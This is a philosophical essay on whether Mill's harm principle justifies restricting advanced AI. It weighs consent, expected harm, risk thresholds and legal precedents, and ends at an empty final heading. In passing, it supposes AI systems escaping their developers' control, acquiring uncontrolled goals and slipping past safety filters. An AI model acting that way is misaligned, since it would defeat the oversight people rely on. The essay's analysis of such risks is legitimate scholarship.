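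When a system escapes its developer's control, no other person comes between the developer and the harm. Mill thought someone who stirs up an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house may deserve punishment. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* suggests people in a mob may not be responsible for what they do, which would make the person who stirred them up the proximate cause. An AI system is a clearer case if, as most people assume, it isn't morally responsible for anything. If it is responsible, it could itself be the proximate cause, but the developer who built and trained it would still be part of the causal chain. So the harm principle covers loss of control on almost any reading, but whether it covers misuse depends a little more on which reading is correct.

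Developers sometimes say that if they stopped, a rival would build the same thing. Bowen uses a standard definition on which an event harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. By that definition, a company that caused a catastrophe would have harmed nobody if its rival would otherwise have caused the same one. This is hard to believe, because a gunman who shoots a woman whom someone else would have shot anyway has surely harmed her. Bowen concedes that it isn't obvious how defenders of the definition should deal with such cases. The argument about rivals is more troublesome for the general-prevention reading, because stopping one company doesn't prevent the catastrophe if another company then causes it. A government would have to restrain both, which is difficult if one of them is abroad.

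### Asking the passengers

Mill left people free to do things that affect others if those others give their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives an example of asking for consent to a risk. You are in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try jumping the gap. It would save five minutes, but there is a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to say no.

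Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5, and thinks three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint. Nobody could reliably estimate the probability that GPT-5 would cause a catastrophe. The good it might do was far greater than five minutes saved, but eight billion lives were at stake rather than four. And the driver asked his passengers, whereas Altman had asked almost nobody. The argument from the unknown probability is the least persuasive, since a probability that nobody knows could be well below 1 per cent. OpenAI went on to release GPT-5 without a catastrophe, which is some evidence that the risk was small but doesn't show that the company was entitled to take it without asking.

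If everyone in the taxi were an adult, understood the odds and agreed to the jump, Mill would presumably let them try it, as long as they endangered nobody outside the car. If one passenger refused, the driver could let her out first. An AI company can't exempt people who refuse the risk of extinction, because they would be exposed to it wherever they went.

People don't accept that risk by using the company's products, either. A customer who subscribes after reading the warnings may have accepted the danger to herself, but she can't accept it for her neighbours. Her subscription is weak evidence that she accepts it even for herself, because she would be just as exposed if she cancelled.

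Doctors deal with this problem by asking each patient for informed consent, and several writers have tried to extend the practice to engineering, land-use planning and business. In *Informed Consent Out of Context*, Hansson (2006) argues that it doesn't work when a project affects people as a group. Häggström explains that giving everyone affected a veto would stop almost any large project, along with the technological progress that has made people richer. Without a veto, some of them will have to live with a risk they refused, and Hansson thinks it wrong to call that informed consent.

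Hansson's dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who thinks it is always wrong to endanger people without their permission. Some philosophers try to escape it by recognising a right only against risks above a certain size. Mill doesn't need to, because he never made consent a condition of every risky project. When people haven't consented, society may interfere but doesn't have to. The Victorians could build a railway without asking everyone who lived near the line, and Parliament could require brakes and signals even if some shareholders hadn't agreed. Eight billion people haven't agreed to advanced AI, so its developers can't claim that it is nobody else's business, but the lack of consent doesn't show that governments should ban it.

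### Can voters consent for everyone?

Häggström accepts that individual consent is impractical for something on this scale, but he still wants companies to have democratic consent, from elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025, he thought neither condition was met. He adds that even if AI killed nobody, it would probably disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. Doing this without asking people seems unjust to him. The harm principle gives less support to that complaint, because Mill did not think society owed protection to everyone who loses work through fair competition.

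Mill would not have treated an election result as consent. He thought "self-government" was a misleading name for democracy, because each person is governed "by all the rest". In practice, the will of the people means the will of the majority, or of "the most active part" of the people, who may want to oppress the others.

Not every majority decision is oppressive. Mill feared majorities most when they tried to impose their own tastes and beliefs on people who were harming nobody. If voters banned AI research because they found thinking machines distasteful, they would be doing what he feared. A ban meant to keep people alive would not be oppressive in this way, although frightened voters can easily exaggerate a danger. A majority that votes to accept the risk of extinction also bears that risk, unlike a town that votes to put its waste dump in the poorest district. But the majority may expect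 to get most of the benefits, and people who would gain little from AI could reasonably object to being outvoted by people who stand to grow rich from it.

A vote can also be useful even if it doesn't count as everyone's consent. Mill describes how earlier peoples limited their rulers by requiring the consent of the community, or of some body meant to represent it, for the more important acts of government. This stopped a king from making those decisions alone, even though it didn't mean that every subject had consented to them. Governments could limit AI companies in the same way by requiring a legislature's approval before anyone trains a system that might be catastrophically dangerous. The companies would then have to persuade people who would be exposed to the danger without sharing in the profits.

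A legislature represents only one country. American voters can decide what American companies may do, but they can't accept the risk of extinction on behalf of people in Brazil or Kenya, who have no vote in American elections and would die in the same catastrophe.

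## Should probability be multiplied by severity?

Suppose a country has 10,000 chemical plants, and each plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of an explosion that would kill 1,000 people nearby. The owner of any one plant can truthfully say that it will probably never explode. But the country would average one explosion a year, so a government that accepted this excuse from every owner would let about 1,000 people die each year.

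Each plant has an expected harm of 0.1 deaths a year, or one every ten years. On the expected-harm reading, the government may make every owner fit a safety valve if it would prevent the explosions and costs little compared with the value of saving a life every ten years. This is so even though almost all the valves will turn out to have been unnecessary.

Averages are less useful for a harm that can happen only once, such as human extinction, but multiplying probability by severity still makes sense from each person's point of view. Anyone who simply wants to stay alive should want the lowest total chance of dying, whatever the cause. Suppose that restricting AI would lower everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, but raise their chance of dying of disease by 1 in 10,000 because new medicines would arrive later. The restriction would make everyone safer, even if the catastrophe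 would probably never have happened without it. This seems the best argument for the expected-harm reading, because it works even for a risk nobody can take twice.

### Feinberg's rules and their legal counterparts

In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* (1978), Feinberg stated a version of the harm principle that covers "the unreasonable risk of harm", and in *Harm to Others* (1984) he gave rules for deciding which risks are unreasonable. The graver a possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state may prohibit the conduct that threatens it. The more valuable the conduct is to the person doing it or to anyone else, the more risk is reasonable. An ambulance driver may therefore run a red light when a commuter may not.

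Feinberg didn't think legislators could weigh probability against severity by arithmetic. *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (Harcourt, 1999) quotes him telling them to rely on their own fallible judgement rather than "spurious formulas". His rules allow a graver harm to justify prohibition at a lower probability, but they don't specify how much lower. The expected-harm reading is more exact, since a harm ten times as grave needs only a tenth of the probability.

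American judges have a formula of this kind for negligence. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was partly to blame when his barge broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. *Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Tradeoffs* (Simons, 2007) explains that under Hand's test, someone who doesn't take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident without it (P) times the size of the loss if the accident happens (L).

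Many people find such calculations callous, and they often mention the Ford Pinto. In the popular story, as Simons retells it in *Negligence* (1999), Ford calculated that stronger fuel tanks would cost $11 a vehicle, or $137.5 million for 12.5 million vehicles. They would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. Ford valued preventing these losses at $49.5 million, so it left the tanks as they were. Simons calls the story mythical, partly because Ford did not rely on these figures when it made the decision. But even in the story, the problem is mostly that Ford valued a life at $200,000. At $1 million a life, preventing the deaths alone would have been worth $180 million, and Hand's formula would have required the stronger tanks.

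Another of Simons's examples is more awkward for anyone who simply adds up benefits. Amy speeds to hospital with a child who needs emergency care. Beatrice speeds to a business meeting, reasonably believing that if she misses it, a new health system will start late and several people may die. Most people would excuse Amy but not Beatrice, although Beatrice might save more lives. AI developers who defend a risky project by citing the diseases it may cure are more like Beatrice. If Beatrice deserves less latitude than Amy, the expected-harm reading may give developers too much credit for future cures.

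Regulators, unlike courts hearing negligence claims, often have to act before anyone can prove an injury. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), manufacturers of lead additives challenged a US Environmental Protection Agency rule that reduced the amount of lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the agency control additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the manufacturers argued that it had to prove actual harm. A federal appeals court disagreed, holding that danger consists of "reciprocal elements of risk and harm", so the agency could act against an unlikely harm if it was serious enough, or a lesser harm if it was likely enough. This sliding scale closely resembles Feinberg's rules, although the court added that the scale had to stay within reasonable limits.

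The European Union's AI Act also defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) presents multiplication as the most straightforward interpretation, but warns that it could classify a very severe but improbable harm as a minimal risk. For example, a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 1,000 people amounts to only 0.0001 expected deaths. The usual worry about human extinction is the opposite, that even a small probability multiplied by eight billion deaths gives a large number.

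### What a restriction on AI would have to achieve

Häggström considers a one-in-a-million chance that GPT-5 would kill everyone. That amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He takes this figure seriously but won't condemn the release on that basis alone, because decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms.

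A restriction would save 8,000 expected lives only if it removed the whole risk, and it would probably cost something too. What matters is how far it lowers the probability of catastrophe. If it lowers the probability by *r* and costs *C* lives, it saves more lives than it costs when

*r* × 8,000,000,000 > *C*.

Suppose a restriction delays medical progress by a year. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would have prevented one death in sixty, about a million more people die because of the delay. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, or 8,000 times as many, so the restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points.

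On these figures, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would not justify the restriction. Even if the restriction eliminated the risk entirely, it would save 8,000 expected lives and lose a million. If the probability of extinction were 1 per cent, the restriction would be worthwhile as long as it removed more than an eightieth of the risk.

A high probability of catastrophe isn't enough to justify a restriction either. Stopping one company will hardly lower the probability if a foreign rival takes its place, and a year's pause will achieve little if developers learn nothing during it and then take the same risk. In *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel warns that a ban might increase the danger by holding back well-intentioned companies while rogue states or terrorists carried on. In that case *r* would be negative, and the restriction would increase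 the expected deaths from catastrophe as well as causing deaths of its own.

Counting lives is crude. New medicines would mostly save older people, whereas extinction would kill children too, so counting years of life instead would make restrictions somewhat easier to justify. Lost liberty should also count against restrictions, although it is hard to say how many lives it is worth.

### Pascal's mugging

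Critics of the expected-harm reading worry that it would let tiny probabilities of vast harms dominate every decision. Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with a mugger who has forgotten to bring a weapon. The mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay him many times over. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But the mugger can keep increasing the promised reward until it is worth more than the wallet, even after Pascal multiplies it by its tiny probability. Pascal always follows expected value, so he hands the wallet over.

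Broughel thinks some advocates of AI regulation do the same thing when they treat any cost as worth bearing to reduce the remotest chance of extinction. He fears that society could bankrupt itself "chasing phantom risks". He also points out that caution can kill people. By some estimates, regulation delayed golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, by as much as ten years.

The story of golden rice is a good reason to count the harm caused by delay, but the expected-harm reading already includes it. In the AI calculation, that harm is the million lives lost while medical progress is delayed. Someone who said that any harm was acceptable to avoid extinction would be leaving those deaths out of the calculation.

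The mugger also has an advantage over advocates of AI regulation, because he can promise as large a reward as he likes. If only people now alive count, a catastrophe can kill at most about eight billion. Häggström considers a probability of 10<sup>-30</sup>, which he thinks is smaller than the chance of setting off a global catastrophe by crossing the street. Multiplying that by eight billion deaths gives an expected harm of far less than a billionth of a death. An expected harm of even one death would require a probability of about one in eight billion.

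The number of expected deaths is much larger if future generations count too. Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> potential future people, by which a one-in-a-million risk means ten billion expected deaths. Häggström now regards this argument as an impractical detour, because the same AI might kill everyone alive today.

Refusing to multiply also causes problems. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1 per cent less likely to work, and then keeps making the same offer. Each exchange looks worthwhile, but after 10,000 of them the chance of getting any extra life is below 1 in 20,000. Always accepting is reckless, but anyone who stops must at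 some point refuse a huge gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, which Beckstead and Thomas call timid. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

This paradox is a serious problem for decision theory, but it has little effect on a calculation limited to people now alive. About ten tenfold increases are enough to get from one death to eight billion, and ten reductions of 0.1 per cent leave 99 per cent of the original probability. The number of deaths would therefore reach its limit long before the probability became tiny.

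A more practical problem is that people can easily invent ways for the world to end, and nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-million danger from a one-in-a-billion one. Removing the first would justify giving up as many as 8,000 lives, and removing the second only eight. Broughel would demand evidence that the danger exists and that the proposed rule would reduce it. He accepts strict controls where a devastating and irreversible harm is "fairly likely", such as with software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. The demand for evidence is sensible, but "fairly likely" is too high a bar. None of the 10,000 chemical plants is fairly likely to explode, yet without safety valves they would together kill about 1,000 people a year. A much lower minimum probability might still be defensible.

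### Would anything remain free?

Nearly everything people do has some expected harm, so on the expected-harm reading the harm principle might seem to protect hardly any liberty. Harcourt argues that something similar had already happened by the 1990s, as campaigners who had once condemned vice as immoral came to condemn it as harmful. By 1999 more than 15 per cent of Chicago had voted itself dry. Mayor Richard Daley defended the latest closures of bars and liquor shops as protecting home values, children and the elderly, and denied trying to bring back Prohibition. Campaigners against pornography and gay bathhouses also turned to arguments about harm. Harcourt concludes that the harm principle has collapsed, because both sides can now point to harms and the principle provides no way to compare them.

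Harcourt was writing about morals laws, but Husak had already raised the same worry about risk in 1995, in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*. Husak accepts that a harm principle has to cover risks, but thinks this enormously expands the state's power. For example, teenagers who drop out of school are arguably more likely to commit crimes, so dropping out risks harm to others, and the state could make it a crime on that basis.

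On the expected-harm reading, though, the state would also have to consider the harm the law itself would do. Criminalising dropouts would punish many teenagers who would never have hurt anyone, and a criminal record might make some of them more dangerous. The same reasoning counts against restricting most users of AI. Suppose that taking a language model away from one chemistry student would lower the probability of extinction by one in a hundred trillion. Multiplied by eight billion deaths, that is less than a ten-thousandth of an expected death, which wouldn't justify much interference with her studies.

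Protecting individuals from interference is harder when millions of them each add a little to the danger. If ten million users each add one in 100 billion to the probability of extinction, together they add 1 in 10,000, which is 800,000 expected deaths. Feinberg saw the same difficulty with alcohol and guns. Most drinkers and gun owners harm nobody, yet letting everyone have alcohol and guns leads to more harm overall, and banning them would stop harmless uses too. He considered licensing a compromise, but thought it often had severe difficulties. With AI, a government could instead regulate the few companies that train the most capable models. This would probably reduce the danger more than policing millions of customers, and would interfere with far fewer people.

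Weighing the drawbacks of a restriction protects liberty only if the people weighing them value liberty. A legislator who sees no value in drinking will readily close the bars. Feinberg tried to make such judgements less arbitrary by asking how "fecund" a liberty is, meaning how many other options it opens up. By that measure, banning people from owning powerful computers would be much worse than banning a handful of companies from training models above a certain size.

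Harcourt is right that the harm principle doesn't settle these comparisons, but that doesn't prove the principle has collapsed, because Mill relied on utility to settle them. This limit does mean that, on the expected-harm reading, liberty depends heavily on the honesty and good judgement of officials, whom Mill was reluctant to trust with preventive power.

### Can small risks to many people add up?

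A one-in-a-million risk of extinction gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying, which is roughly the risk of driving a few hundred miles. The figure of 8,000 deaths comes from adding everyone's risk together. Some philosophers object to justifying policies with such sums, because no single person bears the total. They think a policy should be justifiable to each person separately.

Simons discusses an example that the legal scholar Gregory Keating adapted from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Equipment has crushed a technician during a World Cup broadcast, and the only way to save him is to interrupt the match for half an hour. A billion viewers would each lose a little enjoyment. If these losses could be added together, the total might justify leaving him to die, which seems monstrous. Simons also imagines a driver called Louise, whose bus is full on Monday but carries one passenger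 on Tuesday. If only the total expected harm matters, she may drive faster on Tuesday, yet the lone passenger seems to deserve as much care as the people on the full bus.

Critics of cost-benefit analysis object that adding up costs and benefits fails to respect the separateness of persons, because it allows gains to some people to outweigh losses to others. Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, examines what they would do instead. A rule against exposing anyone to a risk of serious harm would forbid driving. If the rule forbids only unreasonable risks, the critics need a way to identify them, and Fried finds that they either provide none or end up weighing costs and benefits themselves. She concludes that cost-benefit analysis is "currently the only game in town" for useful but risky conduct. Fried's *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* adds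 that principles that do avoid adding up would rule out all action if people applied them to everyday risks.

Attitudes to speed limits support Fried's argument. Most people don't think governments must impose a national limit of 50 miles an hour, although it would save lives and the main drawback would be longer journeys. They seem willing to let some people die so that many others can travel faster, at least when nobody knows in advance who will die.

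Keating challenges Fried's conclusion in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018). One alternative, found in some American safety statutes, is to make companies reduce a risk as far as is feasible, even if the last precautions cost more than they seem to be worth. This rule would be demanding for AI developers, but it wouldn't determine whether they should go ahead if a serious danger remained after every feasible precaution, because stopping the work would not normally count as a feasible precaution.

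For extinction, the dispute matters less than the World Cup example suggests, because the same catastrophe would kill everyone. If the benefits of AI were spread evenly, a restriction that delayed them and led to a million deaths would raise each person's chance of dying by 1 in 8,000. It would still make each person safer overall if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than that. This is the same break-even point as before, and nobody has to sacrifice their own interests for a larger total.

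But the benefits won't be spread evenly. Suppose a cancer patient has a 1 in 10 chance of being saved by a treatment discovered with AI this year, but a restriction would delay the treatment until after her death. The restriction would lower everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. If the government had to side with whoever had the strongest individual complaint, it would side with the patient, even though the restriction would save eight million lives in expectation and might lose only a million. An engineer who lost her career might also have a stronger complaint than any bystander facing a one-in-a-million chance of death. Refusing to add up small risks can therefore make coercion harder to justify.

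Fried's argument is stronger here, because it is hard to believe that eight million expected deaths stop mattering because they are spread across the whole population. The World Cup example is still a good reason to be careful about adding up small benefits. Slightly better chatbots shouldn't outweigh a risk to people's lives just because a billion customers would enjoy them.

### Is this still Mill's principle?

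Cost-benefit analysts would find most of this reasoning familiar, so Mill's contribution needs explaining. On Edwards's interpretation, a government's aim of preventing harm only removes an objection to coercion, one that would apply if the government had some other aim, such as stamping out harmless immorality. The aim doesn't itself give the government a reason to coerce anyone, so the reason has to come from somewhere else. It could be the expected harm that coercion would prevent. Mill's principle would then limit which harms can count in favour of coercion, and those harms would still have to be weighed against the costs.

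This limit rules out more than paternalism. A cost-benefit analyst might favour forcing unwilling engineers to build an AI system that would make everyone much richer. Mill's principle forbids this, because making people richer isn't preventing harm.

When the danger is human extinction, however, the limit excludes almost nobody. If 100,000 people work on advanced AI and accept the risk to themselves, excluding them still leaves 7,999,900,000 others. The expected-harm reading is still a version of Mill's principle, but in this case it gives nearly the same answer as ordinary cost-benefit analysis, if both put the same value on liberty.

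Mill based utility on "the permanent interests of man as a progressive being", and he would probably have valued freedom of inquiry far above what the developers would pay to keep it. But even if the freedom lost to a restriction were worth 100,000 lives, the break-even reduction in the earlier example would rise only from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 7,300.

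## Is there a probability below which coercion is never justified?

Making toast puts the neighbours in slight danger, because the toaster might start a fire that spreads next door and kills somebody. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) puts the chance at something like one in billions, and the neighbours plainly have no right to forbid the toast.

The threshold reading's simple explanation for this is that the probability is too low to count. The reading is also politically attractive because conduct below the threshold stays free, however much or little officials value that conduct. A government could also ignore people who invent one-in-a-trillion ways for the world to end.

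But the toast example supports the threshold reading less than it seems to. If each slice had a one-in-ten-billion chance of killing a neighbour, and people made a billion slices a day, toast would kill about 36 neighbours a year. Governments make manufacturers meet safety standards for toasters, which is coercion, and hardly anyone objects. So the example shows only that such a small risk can't justify banning toast. The expected-harm reading gives the same answer, since a ban would deprive a great many people of toast to save very few lives.

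### Roulette and the river

Smith states the threshold idea as a right that others not expose us to more than some probability, *t*, of harm. Philosophers call this the High Risk Thesis. Smith is writing about moral rights rather than about Mill, but Mill wrote that the interests people must not injure are those that "ought to be considered as rights". Smith also connects rights to coercion, since he thinks that if it would be permissible to stop someone's conduct by force, this is a sign that the conduct infringes a right. If a government may coerce people only to protect such rights, the High Risk Thesis leads to the threshold reading.

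Smith objects to such a threshold. Suppose it is 1 in 500,000. A man takes 100,000 revolvers, puts a single bullet in one of them, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points it at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. If each revolver has six chambers, the chance of killing her is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, so on this view he has infringed no right of hers. But a witness may surely knock the gun out of his hand, and a court may punish him even if it didn't fire. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because with enough revolvers the chance would fall below the new threshold too.

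Part of this reaction may come from distrust of the odds. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines opening a revolver, checking it carefully and finding it empty. He might then say he knew it wasn't loaded, but if somebody pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he could reasonably say no, because so much more would depend on his being right. A witness to the game with 100,000 revolvers might likewise wonder whether the man had counted properly, and the public might wonder whether a developer who announces that the risk of extinction is below one in a million has estimated it properly. But distrust can't be the whole explanation, because the game would still seem wrong if everybody were sure of the odds.

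Smith takes his other example from David McCarthy. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in the pond he shares with his neighbour, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the neighbour to a harmful dose. If he dumps it in the river, each of the million people living downstream faces a one-in-a-million chance. Assuming these risks are independent, the probability that at least one person comes to harm is

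1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.63,

or about 63 per cent (Smith gives 64). If the threshold lies somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and one in a million, using the pond infringes the neighbour's right and using the river infringes nobody's. The High Risk Thesis therefore favours the river, although it would harm one person on average and the pond only a thousandth of a person.

### When everyone dies together

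A one-in-a-million risk of human extinction gives each person the same chance of dying as each person by the river has of being poisoned. But in an extinction everyone dies or nobody does, so the chance that somebody dies is also only one in a million. The objection in the river case, that a probable harm is overlooked because it is spread over many people, therefore doesn't apply.

A per-person threshold does not account for the number of people who would die. The man at the river will probably harm one or two people, if he harms anyone, and the chance of more than five victims is below 1 in 1,000. The extinction would kill eight billion. The High Risk Thesis treats the two risks alike because no individual's probability of being harmed exceeds the threshold, and the result would be the same if only one person were in danger.

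Safety engineers have separate terms for these quantities. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) defines individual risk as one person's yearly probability of death, and societal risk as the probability of an event with many fatalities. A defender of the High Risk Thesis could reply that rights belong to individuals, and that a person's death is no worse for that person because others die too. That may be true, but a government deciding whether to prevent a harm has to consider everyone it would protect. If it could stop only the risk to the hermit or the equally probable risk to humanity, choosing at random would be absurd.

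### Rights, intentions and useful activities

McCarthy rejects the threshold. He holds that every risk to another person, however small, infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. For example, if someone suddenly falls ill and has no time to ask permission, taking a life-saving drug from another person's stockpile is the right thing to do, even though it infringes the owner's rights. This view correctly ranks using the river as worse than using the pond, because using the river infringes a million rights and using the pond only one.

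McCarthy's view is harder to defend for everyday risks such as making toast. If wanting toast is enough to justify infringing the neighbours' rights, those rights can't count for much. Philosophers call this the "cheapening of rights" problem, and it is a fair objection to McCarthy's use of the word "right". For AI, however, his view has sensible results. Developers would owe eight billion people a justification even for a very small risk. To judge that justification, a government would have to consider the size of the risk and what people gained from it. This test is close to the expected-harm reading and sets no minimum probability.

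McCarthy also has to explain why roulette with 100,000 revolvers is so much worse than making toast. Following Judith Jarvis Thomson, he suggests that the player intends to put his neighbour at risk, whereas the person making toast merely knows that he is putting his neighbour at risk. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken. Somebody offers to make him toast if he plays a round of low-risk roulette on his neighbour, and he agrees. He wants only his breakfast, not to endanger her, but he is hardly better than a man who plays for fun. AI developers can likewise truthfully say that they don't intend to endanger anybody, but how much danger they will accept on other people's behalf, and for what purpose, matters more.

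The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that mining, running trains and driving differ from low-risk roulette because they are valuable to society and a normal or important part of people's lives. Smith doubts that this matters. Making toast would be just as innocent if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and roulette would be no better if it were a town's cherished tradition. Nozick's appeal to value seems sounder than his appeal to what is normal. If popularity could make a risky product permissible, an AI company could escape regulation by signing up customers quickly. ChatGPT, for example, had a hundred million users within months of its release.

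In *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm*, Burri (2020) looks instead at the precautions an activity requires. Writing about self-defence, she compares a careful driver whose car goes out of control with a homeowner whose light switch, by a freak coincidence, would electrocute his neighbour. Driving is permissible only with precautions such as proper training and slowing down in bad weather, while switching on a light requires none. Burri therefore counts driving as foreseeably risky and switching on the light as innocent. Building advanced AI is clearly foreseeably risky too. But a government can't use her test to decide what to do if the danger remains too high after developers have taken every precaution.

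### Would a catastrophe need explaining?

Smith's own solution is to measure risk by whether the harm would need a special explanation if it happened. If the man with 100,000 revolvers shot his neighbour, no special explanation would be needed, because the bullet had to be in some chamber, just as some set of numbers has to win the lottery. If somebody died because a neighbour made toast, people would ask how that could have happened, and whether there was faulty wiring, a gas leak or some reason the neighbour didn't put the fire out.

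Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it requires this kind of explanation. He imagines ranking all the ways the world might go, starting with the most normal at rank zero. An action's "normic" risk is high if the harm occurs at or near the top of the ranking, and low if it occurs only much further down. He then restates the High Risk Thesis as a right against high normic risk. Playing roulette infringes this right however many revolvers the player uses, but making toast doesn't.

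In the river case, if people downstream use the water in the ordinary way and some of them might swallow a harmful dose, a poisoning would need no special explanation, so the man infringes a million rights. If the river instead has a high fence around it and trespassers face prosecution, a poisoning would be abnormal, because somebody would have had to climb the fence. Smith accepts that it could then be better to use the river than the pond, even if there were still a 64 per cent chance that someone would climb in and come to harm. He admits that some readers will balk at this, and a public health official certainly should.

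In February 2026, Bove's *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* reported a warning by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. If Smith is right, the comparison with roulette is a substantial claim, because it implies that a catastrophe would be one of the normal results of the race, needing no more explanation than a bullet in a chamber. Someone who believes that developers can't control which goals a system acquires in training will find this plausible. Someone who believes that a catastrophe would require strange goals, careless staff and the failure of several safeguards will think it abnormal, like a toaster fire. Misuse seems abnormal too, since it requires a murderous customer and a failed safety filter, but it would not be very surprising to find such a customer among a hundred million.

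Smith's test therefore depends on the thing people disagree about. It could also permit too much risk. If a company surrounded a dangerous system with safeguards that had a 10 per cent chance of all failing together, an extinction might still be abnormal in Smith's sense, even though the expected harm would be 800 million deaths. Smith mentions that people could have a right against high risk of both kinds, normic and probabilistic. That would be a better rule for governments, but it would still need a minimum probability for abnormal dangers.

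### From two per cent to one in a billion

In *Should GPT exist?*, which he wrote in 2023 while working at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Some readers took this as his estimate of how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, so he explained the difference in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* a few weeks later.

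A 2 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, which is a lot to accept in exchange for the answers. But Aaronson was describing a bargain he would accept, not a limit on the risks companies may impose on everybody else. Faust's bargain is no precedent for imposing such risks, because he gambled with his own soul. Aaronson also did not say that 2 per cent would be acceptable for a product that answered only a few of the questions.

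PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes Russell as saying that humanity would accept an annual risk closer to 1 in 100 million, which amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. Aaronson's figure is two million times higher, but it applies to a single bargain rather than a single year.

In 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court considered how large a risk must be before a regulator may act, in a case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It reasoned that no level was known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. The Court struck the rule down. Justice Stevens, in the leading opinion, held that the agency could act only against a "significant" risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink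 of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but that a reasonable person might well think a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour was.

Stevens didn't say where the line should fall between one in a thousand and one in a billion, although the first is a million times as likely as the second. He left that decision to the agency and called the requirement "not a mathematical straitjacket". An industry witness had estimated that existing exposure would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, which is 1 in 90,000 a year for each worker, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. Stevens declined to say whether such a risk would be significant.

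Legal Planet's *Climate Change Versus the Benzene Case* (2009) criticises the Court for demanding numbers that scientists may not have, which forces agencies either to do nothing or to pretend to be more certain than they are. The criticism is a little harsh, since Stevens wrote that OSHA had no duty to calculate an exact probability, and Justice Powell added that it needn't produce numbers if no known method could supply them. A greater difficulty for AI is that both of Stevens's examples describe the danger to one person. If everyone alive took one drink of the water in his example, about eight people would die. A one-in-a-billion risk of extinction has the same expected number of deaths, but it could kill everyone.

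### Limits for reactors and aircraft

Regulators of dangerous industries have set numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between the two, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further precautions would grossly exceed their benefit. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts this to one such failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying.

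The British scheme combines the two readings of the harm principle. It has an upper and a lower risk threshold, and officials weigh costs against benefits between them. This is more sensible than a single threshold, because a plant just below the upper one still has to improve. But the scheme's figures suit reactors, which can't kill everyone. A one-in-a-million yearly risk of extinction would count as "broadly acceptable", although its expected harm is 8,000 deaths a year.

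Some regulators deal with this by plotting the number of deaths against how often an accident of that size may happen, so that larger accidents have to be rarer. If a government tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people, and the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing eight billion people is 1 in 800 billion a year. No developer could demonstrate that its work was that safe. A threshold that falls in proportion to severity is also a limit on expected harm, so it doesn't protect conduct merely because disaster is improbable.

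A government might still decide to ignore any risk too small for anyone to detect. Hansson shows that such risks can be large. If a chemical raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10 to 10.5 per cent, it gives five people cancer, but researchers can't distinguish the increase from chance. There are no past cases of human extinction to count, so failure to detect a risk of it is poor evidence that the risk is negligible. Governments have a good practical reason to disregard dangers for which nobody has any evidence, however terrible they would be, but this rule about evidence doesn't establish a probability below which they must leave a well-supported danger alone.

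### Numbers for AI

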